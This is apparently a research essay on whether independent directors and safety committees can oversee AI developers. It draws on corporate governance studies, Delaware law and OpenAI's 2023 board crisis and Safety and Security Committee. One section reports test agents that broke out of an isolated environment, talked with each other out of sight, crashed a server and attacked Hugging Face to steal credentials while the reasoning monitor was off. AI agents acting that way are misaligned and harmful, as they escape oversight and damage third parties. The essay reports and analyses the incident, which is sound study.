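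The 2025 changes, known as Senate Bill 21, followed companies' complaints about court decisions such as *In re Match Group*. That decision had expanded the courts' strictest form of review for deals with controlling shareholders, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026). The changes created the presumption in favor of directors who meet the stock exchange's standards. To overcome it, a shareholder needs detailed facts showing that the director has a significant stake in the deal, or significant ties to someone who does.

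The statute also provides that nomination by a person with a material interest in a transaction is not "of itself" evidence against a director, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. If a shareholder challenged a chief executive's pay, showing that the chief executive had nominated every director who approved it would not be enough, although it could count alongside other facts. A reasonable argument for the rule is that Coles and colleagues found a tendency across many boards, which can't prove that a particular director was disloyal. But the statute gives more weight to a test that doesn't take the tendency into account.

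Shareholders quickly challenged the law. Some academics had argued that it unconstitutionally limited the powers of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026). The state's Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. It also allowed the law to apply to past transactions, except in disputes where shareholders had sued or made demands before February 17, 2025, as Sidley explains. The court ruled on the legislature's powers, not on whether the exchanges' standards are a good way to identify independent directors.

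In June 2026 the Court of Chancery extended the presumption to lawsuits that shareholders bring on a company's behalf (*Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144*, 2026). The case, *Ayers v. Foley*, concerned an equity grant at the title insurer FNF. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reads the decision as applying the presumption to questions of director independence across Delaware law.

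The presumption covers only directors of companies with listed shares. Shareholders of an unlisted AI developer incorporated in Delaware could still ask a judge to consider a director's friendships under the older approach. Members of the public could not, because only shareholders can bring this kind of lawsuit.

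## What overseers risk, and whether accounting evidence carries over to AI safety

A director with no ties to the chief executive may still prefer to avoid an argument. Fama and Jensen expected concern for reputation to overcome this reluctance. Their theory holds only if directors lose something by missing misconduct and don't lose more by objecting to it. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly by counting the board seats that directors gain or lose after an accounting scandal or a dissenting vote.

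### What directors lose when the accounts were wrong

Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, followed the outside directors of 409 US companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2001. Of these companies, 264 had overstated their profit, 69 had understated it, and 76 restated for technical reasons, such as a change in an accounting rule. If directors suffer for poor oversight, those at companies that had overstated profit should lose their seats most often, and a technical restatement should make little difference.

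| Companies | Outside directors who left within three years |
|---|---|
| Had overstated profit | 48% |
| Similar industry and performance, no restatement | 33% |
| Had understated profit | 28% |
| Made a technical change | 19% |

Directors tend to leave companies that perform badly anyway, so the best estimate of the penalty is the 15-point gap between the first two rows. Directors of the companies that had overstated profit also lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards, roughly twice the share lost by directors of the matched companies. Audit committee members lost the most. When the wrong accounts covered six more quarters, ordinary outside directors lost a further 0.18 seats elsewhere on average, and audit committee members lost a further 0.36.

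Some of these directors may have left by choice, and Srinivasan couldn't distinguish them from directors who were pushed out. New chief executives also tend to replace directors, although the pattern held in 51 pairs of companies where both had changed their chief executive. A restatement also means that someone found the error. An audit committee that uncovers an old mistake and insists on correcting it could suffer the same penalty as one that ignored it, which gives directors who know this a reason not to look hard for errors.

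Lawsuits affect directors slightly differently from restatements. Fich and Shivdasani (2007), in *Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth*, found that outside directors were no more likely than usual to leave a company after shareholders sued it for fraud, but lost a significant number of seats on other boards. One possible reason they stayed is that a lawsuit, unlike a restatement, is not an admission of error, and a board may unite to fight it. The directors were more likely to lose seats at companies with stronger governance, whose value rose when they left. A reputation for weak oversight may therefore do little harm to a director who is happy to sit on undemanding boards.

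### How rarely directors pay damages

Outside directors almost never pay damages themselves. In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found thirteen cases over 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs that neither the company nor an insurer covered. Only one of these payments came after a trial, and ten of the cases involved claims of failed oversight.

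The best-known cases had only just happened. Twelve former directors of WorldCom, a telecommunications company that went bankrupt after an accounting fraud, paid $24.75 million between them in a settlement. A former SEC chairman predicted that the deal would "send a shudder through boardrooms". Ten former Enron directors paid $13 million to settle with shareholders and another $1.5 million to settle a government suit over employee benefits.

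Black and colleagues thought personal payments by directors would remain rare because the company must be insolvent, the likely damages must exceed its insurance, the legal claim must be unusually strong, and the people at fault must be rich enough to be worth pursuing. Otherwise both sides usually prefer to let the insurer pay. For example, if shareholders' lawyers reject an insurer's $40 million settlement offer because they want each director to contribute $500,000, they risk losing the $40 million at trial for a gain that would barely change the total.

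Srinivasan's data support the same conclusion. The SEC took enforcement action against 65 of the 409 companies but cited no outside directors. Shareholders named only 78 of the 2,016 outside directors in lawsuits, and no director paid any part of the settlements whose terms were available.

Directors may still respond to a risk that rarely becomes real. Linck, Netter and Yang (2008), in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found that audit committees met more than twice as often after the Act as before it. Median pay per director rose by more than 50 percent between 2001 and 2004, and in a small sample of companies the median premium for directors' liability insurance rose by more than 150 percent. The Act also gave committees more work, so fear of lawsuits explains only part of these increases.

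Evidence from China better isolates the effect of fear. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that independent directors were more likely to vote against management after a regulator penalized another director in their board network for negligence. The effect was long-lasting, and it was stronger when the two directors shared personal characteristics. An occasional penalty could therefore influence many directors who never receive one, if it falls on a person and not only on a company.

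### What happens to directors who object

US companies don't publish how individual directors vote, but listed companies in China have had to disclose dissenting votes since 2004. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected 859 proposals that drew dissent between 2004 and 2012. These were a tiny fraction of all proposals. The average company in a 2004 survey voted on about 27 a year, and China had 2,494 listed companies by 2012.

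Their main method compares directors who voted on the same proposal. In simplified form:

**dissent = b × director's characteristics + effect of the proposal + chance**

Suppose three independent directors vote on a loan to the controlling shareholder, and only one objects. All three voted on the same loan, so the difference must come from the directors themselves, including what each of them knew, and not from the loan's quality. Comparing directors on the same board also avoids much of the endogeneity problem.

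Younger directors and those with stronger reputations dissented more often, as Fama and Jensen's theory would predict. First-term directors dissented less than second-term directors, who had no reappointment to lose because Chinese directors can serve only two three-year terms at a company. This suggests that the hope of reappointment discourages objections, and that an overseer might be more willing to object if given a single long term instead of two short ones.

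Directors who dissented later gained more seats on other boards than colleagues who did not, and regulators were less likely to punish them for the company's wrongdoing. But *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another Chinese study, found that vigilant directors were not rewarded in the long run, possibly because many companies prefer lax ones. Fich and Shivdasani found something similar in the United States, where mainly well-governed companies penalized directors for weak oversight.

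The dissenting votes rarely stopped a proposal, but they mattered because other people learned of them. The company's share price fell by an average of 2.6 percent around the time of the dissent, press coverage rose to more than four times its normal level, banks cut credit and regulators took more enforcement action. An overseer who objects in a closed meeting brings none of this outside pressure on the company and gains no public reputation for objecting.

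### The duty to monitor

Delaware law gives directors another reason to pay attention by requiring them to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company. Lawyers call a suit for breach of this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. The most important recent case for product safety is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the ice cream maker Blue Bell.

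In early 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, killed three Blue Bell customers. The company recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. A shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued its directors and executives. He alleged that food safety problems had worsened before the outbreak but that the board's records showed no discussion of them, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. The court also credited his allegation that the board had no food safety committee, according to the law firm Willkie (2019).

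A lower court dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it. The court held that directors may have acted in bad faith if they made no effort to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation" (quoted in Jones Day, 2019). It decided only that the allegations were serious enough for the case to continue, not that the directors were liable.

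A frontier AI developer's board could hardly argue that model safety is a side issue, but its duty to oversee safety is easy to satisfy. Suppose Developer A has no procedure for telling its directors about dangerous test results, while Developer B has a safety committee that receives a two-page summary every quarter and has never asked a question. After a disaster, A's directors would be in serious trouble, but B's would have a good defense, because liability depends mainly on whether directors tried to set up a system and whether they knowingly ignored its warnings. The duty therefore gives a board a stronger reason to create a committee than to make it effective.

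The reference to compliance may also matter, because food makers have detailed safety laws to comply with, while AI developers have had few until recently. A court might treat a danger that no law covers as an ordinary business risk. This question is unsettled in Delaware, where no court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk as of May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Caremark claims rarely get far in court in any industry. Writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, Yehonatan Shiman said that a suit against Meta, which reached trial in July 2025, was perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company's director to do so.

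### What AI safety has in place of accounts and restatements

The research on company boards comes from a setting where several institutions make bad oversight visible and sometimes costly. AI safety has partial equivalents:

| What company boards have behind them | Nearest equivalent for AI safety in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An outside auditor checks the accounts against common standards | California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, but no outside audit |
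| A restatement corrects published figures that were wrong | Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Shareholders can sue over false statements or failed monitoring | Shareholders can sue AI developers too, but members of the public can't bring these suits |
| The SEC enforces disclosure rules | The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

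The biggest gap is in the second row. A restatement identifies a figure that the audit committee should have caught, even if nobody lost money because of it. An incident report records that something went wrong, but that could happen even after careful oversight. A reckless approval, meanwhile, may lead to no incident. Researchers therefore have no equivalent of Srinivasan's list of 409 companies.

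The new laws also fine companies. This is closer to the American pattern, in which the company and its insurer pay, than to the Chinese one, in which regulators penalize individual directors and other directors notice.

Securities law is starting to fill part of the gap. In October 2026 Anthropic registered to sell its shares to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its commitment to safety and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue directors over important false statements in such a filing, and Black and colleagues considered this one of the few claims that could cost outside directors their own money. So a developer that misled investors about safety could face the same kind of suit as one that misled them about profit. But the law compensates investors for their losses, and a model could do great harm to the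 public without making the company's filings false.

### If failure is harder to see

These differences may mean that the company evidence overstates what AI overseers can do. Even the modest benefits that some researchers find depend on failures becoming public. Suppose a director earns $400,000 a year from other board seats and would lose a quarter of it after a public failure. If careless oversight leads to a serious failure one time in five, and half of those failures become public, carelessness costs the director an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $10,000. If only one failure in twenty becomes public, the average cost falls to $1,000, which is unlikely to persuade a director to challenge the chief executive.

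Accounting and AI safety also differ in who could expose a failure. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, note that employees, industry regulators and stock analysts come across signs of fraud in their normal work, so they can detect it with little extra effort. Analysts who follow an AI developer study its revenue, and regulators of AI safety have little experience so far. That leaves employees, whom SB 53 protects when they report certain dangers.

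Concern for reputation might even push AI overseers toward approval. If a committee delays a harmless model by three months, everyone can see the lost revenue, but if the model was dangerous, nobody can prove that the delay prevented a disaster. An audit committee that forces a correction can at least show which number was wrong.

Several legal scholars expect overseers to give way for related reasons. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) argues that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well equipped to ensure safety. It warns of "amoral drift", in which a company founded for a social purpose gradually shifts to pursuing profit, partly because employees who hold shares care about what those shares are worth. Gadinis (2026) similarly describes OpenAI's latest restructuring as mission authority yielding to capital. The law professors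 Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir call the influence of public-interest directors at such companies "largely symbolic", because these directors usually lack shareholders' backing or financial leverage.

### If the powers are greater

Alternatively, the company evidence may understate what AI overseers can do. Most studies concern directors who could in principle refuse a plan but seldom do. OpenAI's safety committee has a specific power to halt a release, and Anthropic's trust can replace most of the board. OpenAI's management can foresee needing the committee's cooperation on a release, so it has a reason to prepare for the committee's questions.

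Prestige may also help. *Independent Director Reputation Incentives* found that companies took fewer actions that hurt shareholders when more of their independent directors ranked that board seat highly among the seats they held. Overseeing a leading AI developer is probably many overseers' most prominent role, so they may put more effort into it and be more reluctant to risk losing it.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry about these powers. They study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose but who can override investors to pursue a social mission. They know of only three companies where such guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but argue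 that they may also do too much and defeat their own purpose.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, which the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Lawsuits and boycotts followed, several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, despite the directors' opposition.

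Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board tried to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but he returned and most of the directors left. They think Anthropic has reduced this risk by letting a large enough majority of shareholders remove the trustees' power, but that this provision also makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

Two failures are little evidence for a general rule, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The history of Ben & Jerry's can also be read more favorably. The paper reports that for about two decades the directors and Unilever resolved their conflicts privately. If Unilever sometimes gave way, the directors constrained it for years without public notice, and the public fight was the exception. Such influence would be just as hard to see at an AI developer.

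The examples are better evidence that a formal power may fail in a serious conflict. Investors, employees and business partners can make it too damaging to use, or the company can try to change the rules. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement with it. Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two developers would do much for the public, because less cautious rivals could take up profitable opportunities the guardians rejected.

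A legal requirement for every developer would reduce that last problem. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. This might not be enough, because the committees could do little, like the inactive audit committees in Beasley's thesis. Lawmakers could also require developers to disclose when a committee member votes against a release, as listed companies in China must when a director dissents.

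## OpenAI: a board that dismissed its chief executive and a committee that can halt releases

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. A committee of the board later asked to delay two models and met no resistance, according to its chair. Both bodies tried to overrule management, but the dismissal threatened the whole company, while the committee's requests affected only launch dates.

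### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its directors did not answer to shareholders. Three of the six directors worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner. On November 17, the three outsiders and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. They didn't need anyone else's consent, including that of Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

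The board announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, but gave no examples. Toner gave several in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. If she is right, Altman behaved much like the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model, who shares less information with a strict board.

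The outside directors learned more from a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever sent them, based largely on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Both later testified in cofounder Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, and Murati said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The outside directors therefore depended heavily on two senior employees, either of whom could have kept quiet.

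A former safety employee, an expert on nonprofit governance and one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman also testified. All three suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, Piedmont Exedra reported.

Altman testified in May 2026 and rebutted the criticism of his leadership, according to Fortune (2026). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He conceded that he had not told the truth at times in his life and that he had heard of business associates calling him a liar. The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the jury ruled only on Musk's claims, not on whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman.

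The law firm WilmerHale had examined that question more directly. It interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of its conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

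The review supports the company's side, although the reconstituted board commissioned it and OpenAI never published it in full. Its finding about safety is also narrower than it may sound, because a board that can't trust what the chief executive tells it can't oversee safety well, even if it has no complaint about a particular product.

### Why the board had to give way

Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them along with Altman. Many employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors could replace the chief executive, but not the hundreds of people who knew how to build and run the models.

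Altman returned under an agreement that removed Sutskever, Toner and McCauley from the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by two new outsiders, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman gave up his board seat but regained it after WilmerHale's review.

The dismissal is evidence that formally independent directors sometimes do act independently. All three outsiders voted against the most powerful person in the company, which very few directors studied in the finance literature ever do. Toner joined the board in 2021, two years after Altman became chief executive, so even a co-opted director (one who joins during the chief executive's tenure) can vote to dismiss him.

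The directors' willingness to act was not enough. They had not secured the support of employees or investors, and employees who asked for reasons got almost none. Like dissenting directors in China, they needed other people to respond, in this case their own staff, and withholding their evidence made a response much less likely.

The employees may also have been right. Most of them knew Altman better than the outsiders did, and WilmerHale's findings suggest that the board had been careless. A company is not obviously safer if four people can remove its leader without explanation. Either way, future directors know that they could lose their own seats if they dismiss Altman.

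### From giving advice to halting releases

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, soon after dissolving a team that worked on controlling future AI systems. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, had resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". Altman himself led the new committee (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board.

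When the review ended in September, Altman left the committee. His departure seemed intended to address concerns about conflicts of interest, Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, wrote. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee's powers grew in two steps:

| Date | Directors on the committee | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
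| May 2024 | Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel | Make recommendations |
| September 2024 | Kolter, D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general | Delay a release, "along with the full board" |
| October 2025 | The same four | Require safety measures or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds |

The September 2024 wording left some doubt about how much the committee could do without the full board, which included Altman. The 2025 text gives the power to halt releases to the committee itself. That text comes from agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and had spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure.

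OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, says the nonprofit would have become a separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. The two attorneys general, who had legal power over OpenAI, intervened after management had announced the plan and got it changed. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission.

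The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out what the committee can do:

1. It oversees and reviews the safety and security practices of the whole OpenAI group in developing and deploying models.
2. It has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the Foundation and the company.
3. It can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems".
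4. Its chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and board committees. The chair also receives whatever information those directors regularly get, and anything more they get about safety.

When committee members or the company's directors decide a safety question, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. This rule removes, at least formally, the conflict between owners and the public that the NYSE's test was not designed to detect.

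OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell how broadly it interprets "safety and security". The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but doesn't need the attorney general's consent. The agreement sets no independence test for committee members, and only the chair is barred from sitting on the company's board.

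Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). The agreements may mainly make those powers harder to take away. Either attorney general could object if the Foundation weakened the committee. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute under the California agreement, to which members of the public are not parties.

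### What separates the Foundation from the company

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. But most of the people who would exercise this power sit on the company's board themselves. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), the Foundation had ten directors in September 2026, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. Later that month Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors therefore serve on both boards, and their votes would be more than enough to change the committee's authority.

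If the committee's members from 2024 still serve, Christiano is its fifth member, and three of the five, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, also oversee the company's business. This could help them, since directors who know the company's plans are harder to mislead. But directors who have approved a launch date may find it awkward to say later that the launch is unsafe.

The Foundation also gains when the company does well. After the restructuring it owned about 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Not For Private Gain put the stake's value at close to $200 billion in 2026. If a delay reduced the company's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would have almost $2 billion less for its work on disease and other causes. The rule that only the mission counts may not remove this pressure, because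 curing diseases is arguably part of a mission to benefit humanity.

The committee appears to have little staff support. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any Foundation staff who work on overseeing the company. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the trial about staff for safety research, he called the Foundation "a grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The California agreement lets the Foundation demand staff and other resources from the company, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. So a lack of staff would be partly the Foundation's own choice.

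OpenAI's chief financial officer has told employees that the company will sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not necessarily bring stricter independence rules. Since the Foundation alone appoints the directors, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, which the exchanges exempt from having an independent majority. The California agreement requires such a majority anyway. Under that agreement, an independent director may have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but the company's own board decides who meets this standard.

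### Paul Christiano and the formal test

According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on training models with human feedback, now a standard method. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He sits on the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

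He would pass the NYSE's test for former employees, because he left OpenAI about five years before his appointment. Any shares he might have kept would not count against him. He is also a senior adviser at the federal center that evaluates AI models, which creates a different conflict. He will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

Other measures make Christiano look less independent. He worked under Altman for about two years, and Wintoki and Xi counted such professional connections as a sign of a friendly director. He also joined the board while Altman was chief executive, so he counts as co-opted. However, Bowen and Taillard's results suggest that a former employee's knowledge is valuable on a board. Christiano has worked on the technical problems that the committee must judge, which few outsiders have done.

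Christiano's public statement is more informative than his employment dates. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was not an endorsement, and that people should judge developers by results they can verify from outside. Unlike the companies in Cohen and colleagues' study, which favored optimistic stock analysts, OpenAI recruited someone who thinks it is doing too little about this risk. Christiano could still become more lenient once he works with management regularly, but that would contradict his public statement.

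The same measures give very different results for the Foundation's board as a whole. D'Angelo is the only director who was on the board when Altman became chief executive in 2019, and the only one left of the three outsiders who voted to dismiss him. The other directors, except Altman, joined when he returned or later.

| Measure | Directors who qualify | Share of eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Not an OpenAI employee | Everyone except Altman | 91% |
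| Not an employee, and no commercial tie to OpenAI or its market on Not For Private Gain's list | Christiano, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Seligman | 45% |
| Not an employee, and on the board before Altman became chief executive | D'Angelo | 9% |
| Meets all three conditions | Nobody | 0% |

The 45 percent figure is strict because it counts even modest ties. Quora, which D'Angelo runs, is a major customer of OpenAI. Taylor's company Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. The NYSE's rules would probably allow most such ties, especially those with large customers such as the banks.

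The 9 percent figure warrants even more caution, because a director who joined under Altman does not necessarily owe him the seat. The attorneys general required OpenAI to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano's appointment owed more to that pressure than to any favor from Altman. The measure would also count a harsh critic and an old friend the same way if they joined on the same day. It does reflect a real change in the board, since two of the three outsiders willing to dismiss Altman lost their seats for it.

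His appointment may not fully satisfy the agreements either. Delaware requires two directors who are not on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. California requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" refers to those who were directors in October 2025, one of them would have to leave the company's board. California's attorney general may well read the word more loosely.

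### Two delays that nobody announced

Critics doubted from the start that the Foundation's control meant much. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Around the same time, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

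Kolter testified under oath in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that the committee had also delayed models by asking for more information or data before its final review, which it had often done, and that nobody had pushed back.

This testimony is the best direct evidence that an AI developer's independent overseers have constrained it. Management had planned to release the models earlier, but the committee's requests delayed them. The testimony became public only because of Musk's lawsuit. Without it, the public record would still suggest that the committee had never delayed anything. Other developers' overseers may have had similar successes that nobody outside the company knows about.

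The evidence is still thin. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. His description would fit either a three-day wait for a missing test report or a two-month wait while engineers fixed a dangerous flaw. The delays may have happened before the attorneys general strengthened the committee's position.

The lack of resistance may mean that managers accept the committee's authority and prepare for its questions, as an effective overseer would want. It may also mean that the committee has asked only for delays that did the company little harm. A request to hold back a major model for months while a rival launched its own would be a better test, but there is no public record of such a request.

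### The agents that escaped from a test

The largest known safety failure at OpenAI began long before any release. In 2026 the company was testing unreleased models as agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the main events from documents published by OpenAI and others:

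- *May 12:* Agents that should have been isolated from one another begin to communicate on an internal message board. A team at OpenAI notices this during the month but does not grasp what it means.
- *June 27:* Staff link suspicious activity to a security test, but advise that stopping the test "was not required".
- *July 4:* The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI repairs it and resumes the tests on July 7.
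- *Later in July:* About 700 agents take part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face and steal internal credentials.
- *July 16:* Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI then realizes that its own models were responsible, about a week after the event, and discloses this on July 21.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. It said the SSC would oversee its investigation, but there is no public record of what the committee knew or did before July 21. If staff told the committee about the earlier problems, it apparently allowed the tests to continue. It seems more likely that they did not tell the committee, and that it lacked information it needed, because many of OpenAI's own employees had not understood what was happening.

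The committee's strongest power, halting a release, was of little use here because these models did damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The committee also oversees model development and can require safety measures, so it probably had the authority to stop the tests. But although releases come to it for approval, it may not learn of a risky test unless an employee reports it.

In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, its next major model, after a preliminary finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest risk category under OpenAI's rules. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. It is not publicly known whether the committee asked for the pause, approved it or was only told about it.

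OpenAI's written safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, were supposed to set out safeguards for a model this capable before one existed, but they did not. The rules call for a review at least once a year, yet by September OpenAI had not updated them since April 2025. In 2024 OpenAI had announced that the SSC would approve its safety framework. A well-informed committee could have insisted on an update before the incident, so these failures count against the SSC's oversight even if nobody told it about the escaping agents.

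### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the attack independently.

OpenAI said publicly that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose specific reasons or link the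 dismissals to METR.

The three gave their side in a letter to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied giving a news site information about how hard Astra was to monitor. Their accounts differ:

| Researcher | Their account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him in person that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
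| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported at once when she opened a sensitive message by accident |
| Balesni | He was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that senior leaders knew about the work |

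Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that holds dangerous technology has good reason to enforce its confidentiality rules, and it may be unable to defend itself fully without revealing more confidential information. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well. But Korbak's account matters even if OpenAI had valid grounds, because the company has not explained which contacts with an outside investigator it allows, and its remaining employees have to guess.

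That uncertainty could reduce what the committee learns. Part-time directors without staff depend on employees to tell them about problems that management has missed or played down, just as Toner and her colleagues depended on Sutskever and Murati. In the earlier battery example, the chief executive told a strict board about the fault only if the chance of discovery was above 10 percent. If a few dismissals made engineers more cautious, and the chance that one would warn the directors about a similar fault fell from 15 percent to 5 percent, the chief executive would do better to hide it. This could happen even if every dismissal was justified, as long as employees believed otherwise.

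The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it did not. In November, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce began assessments inside OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols for these assessments cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of results.

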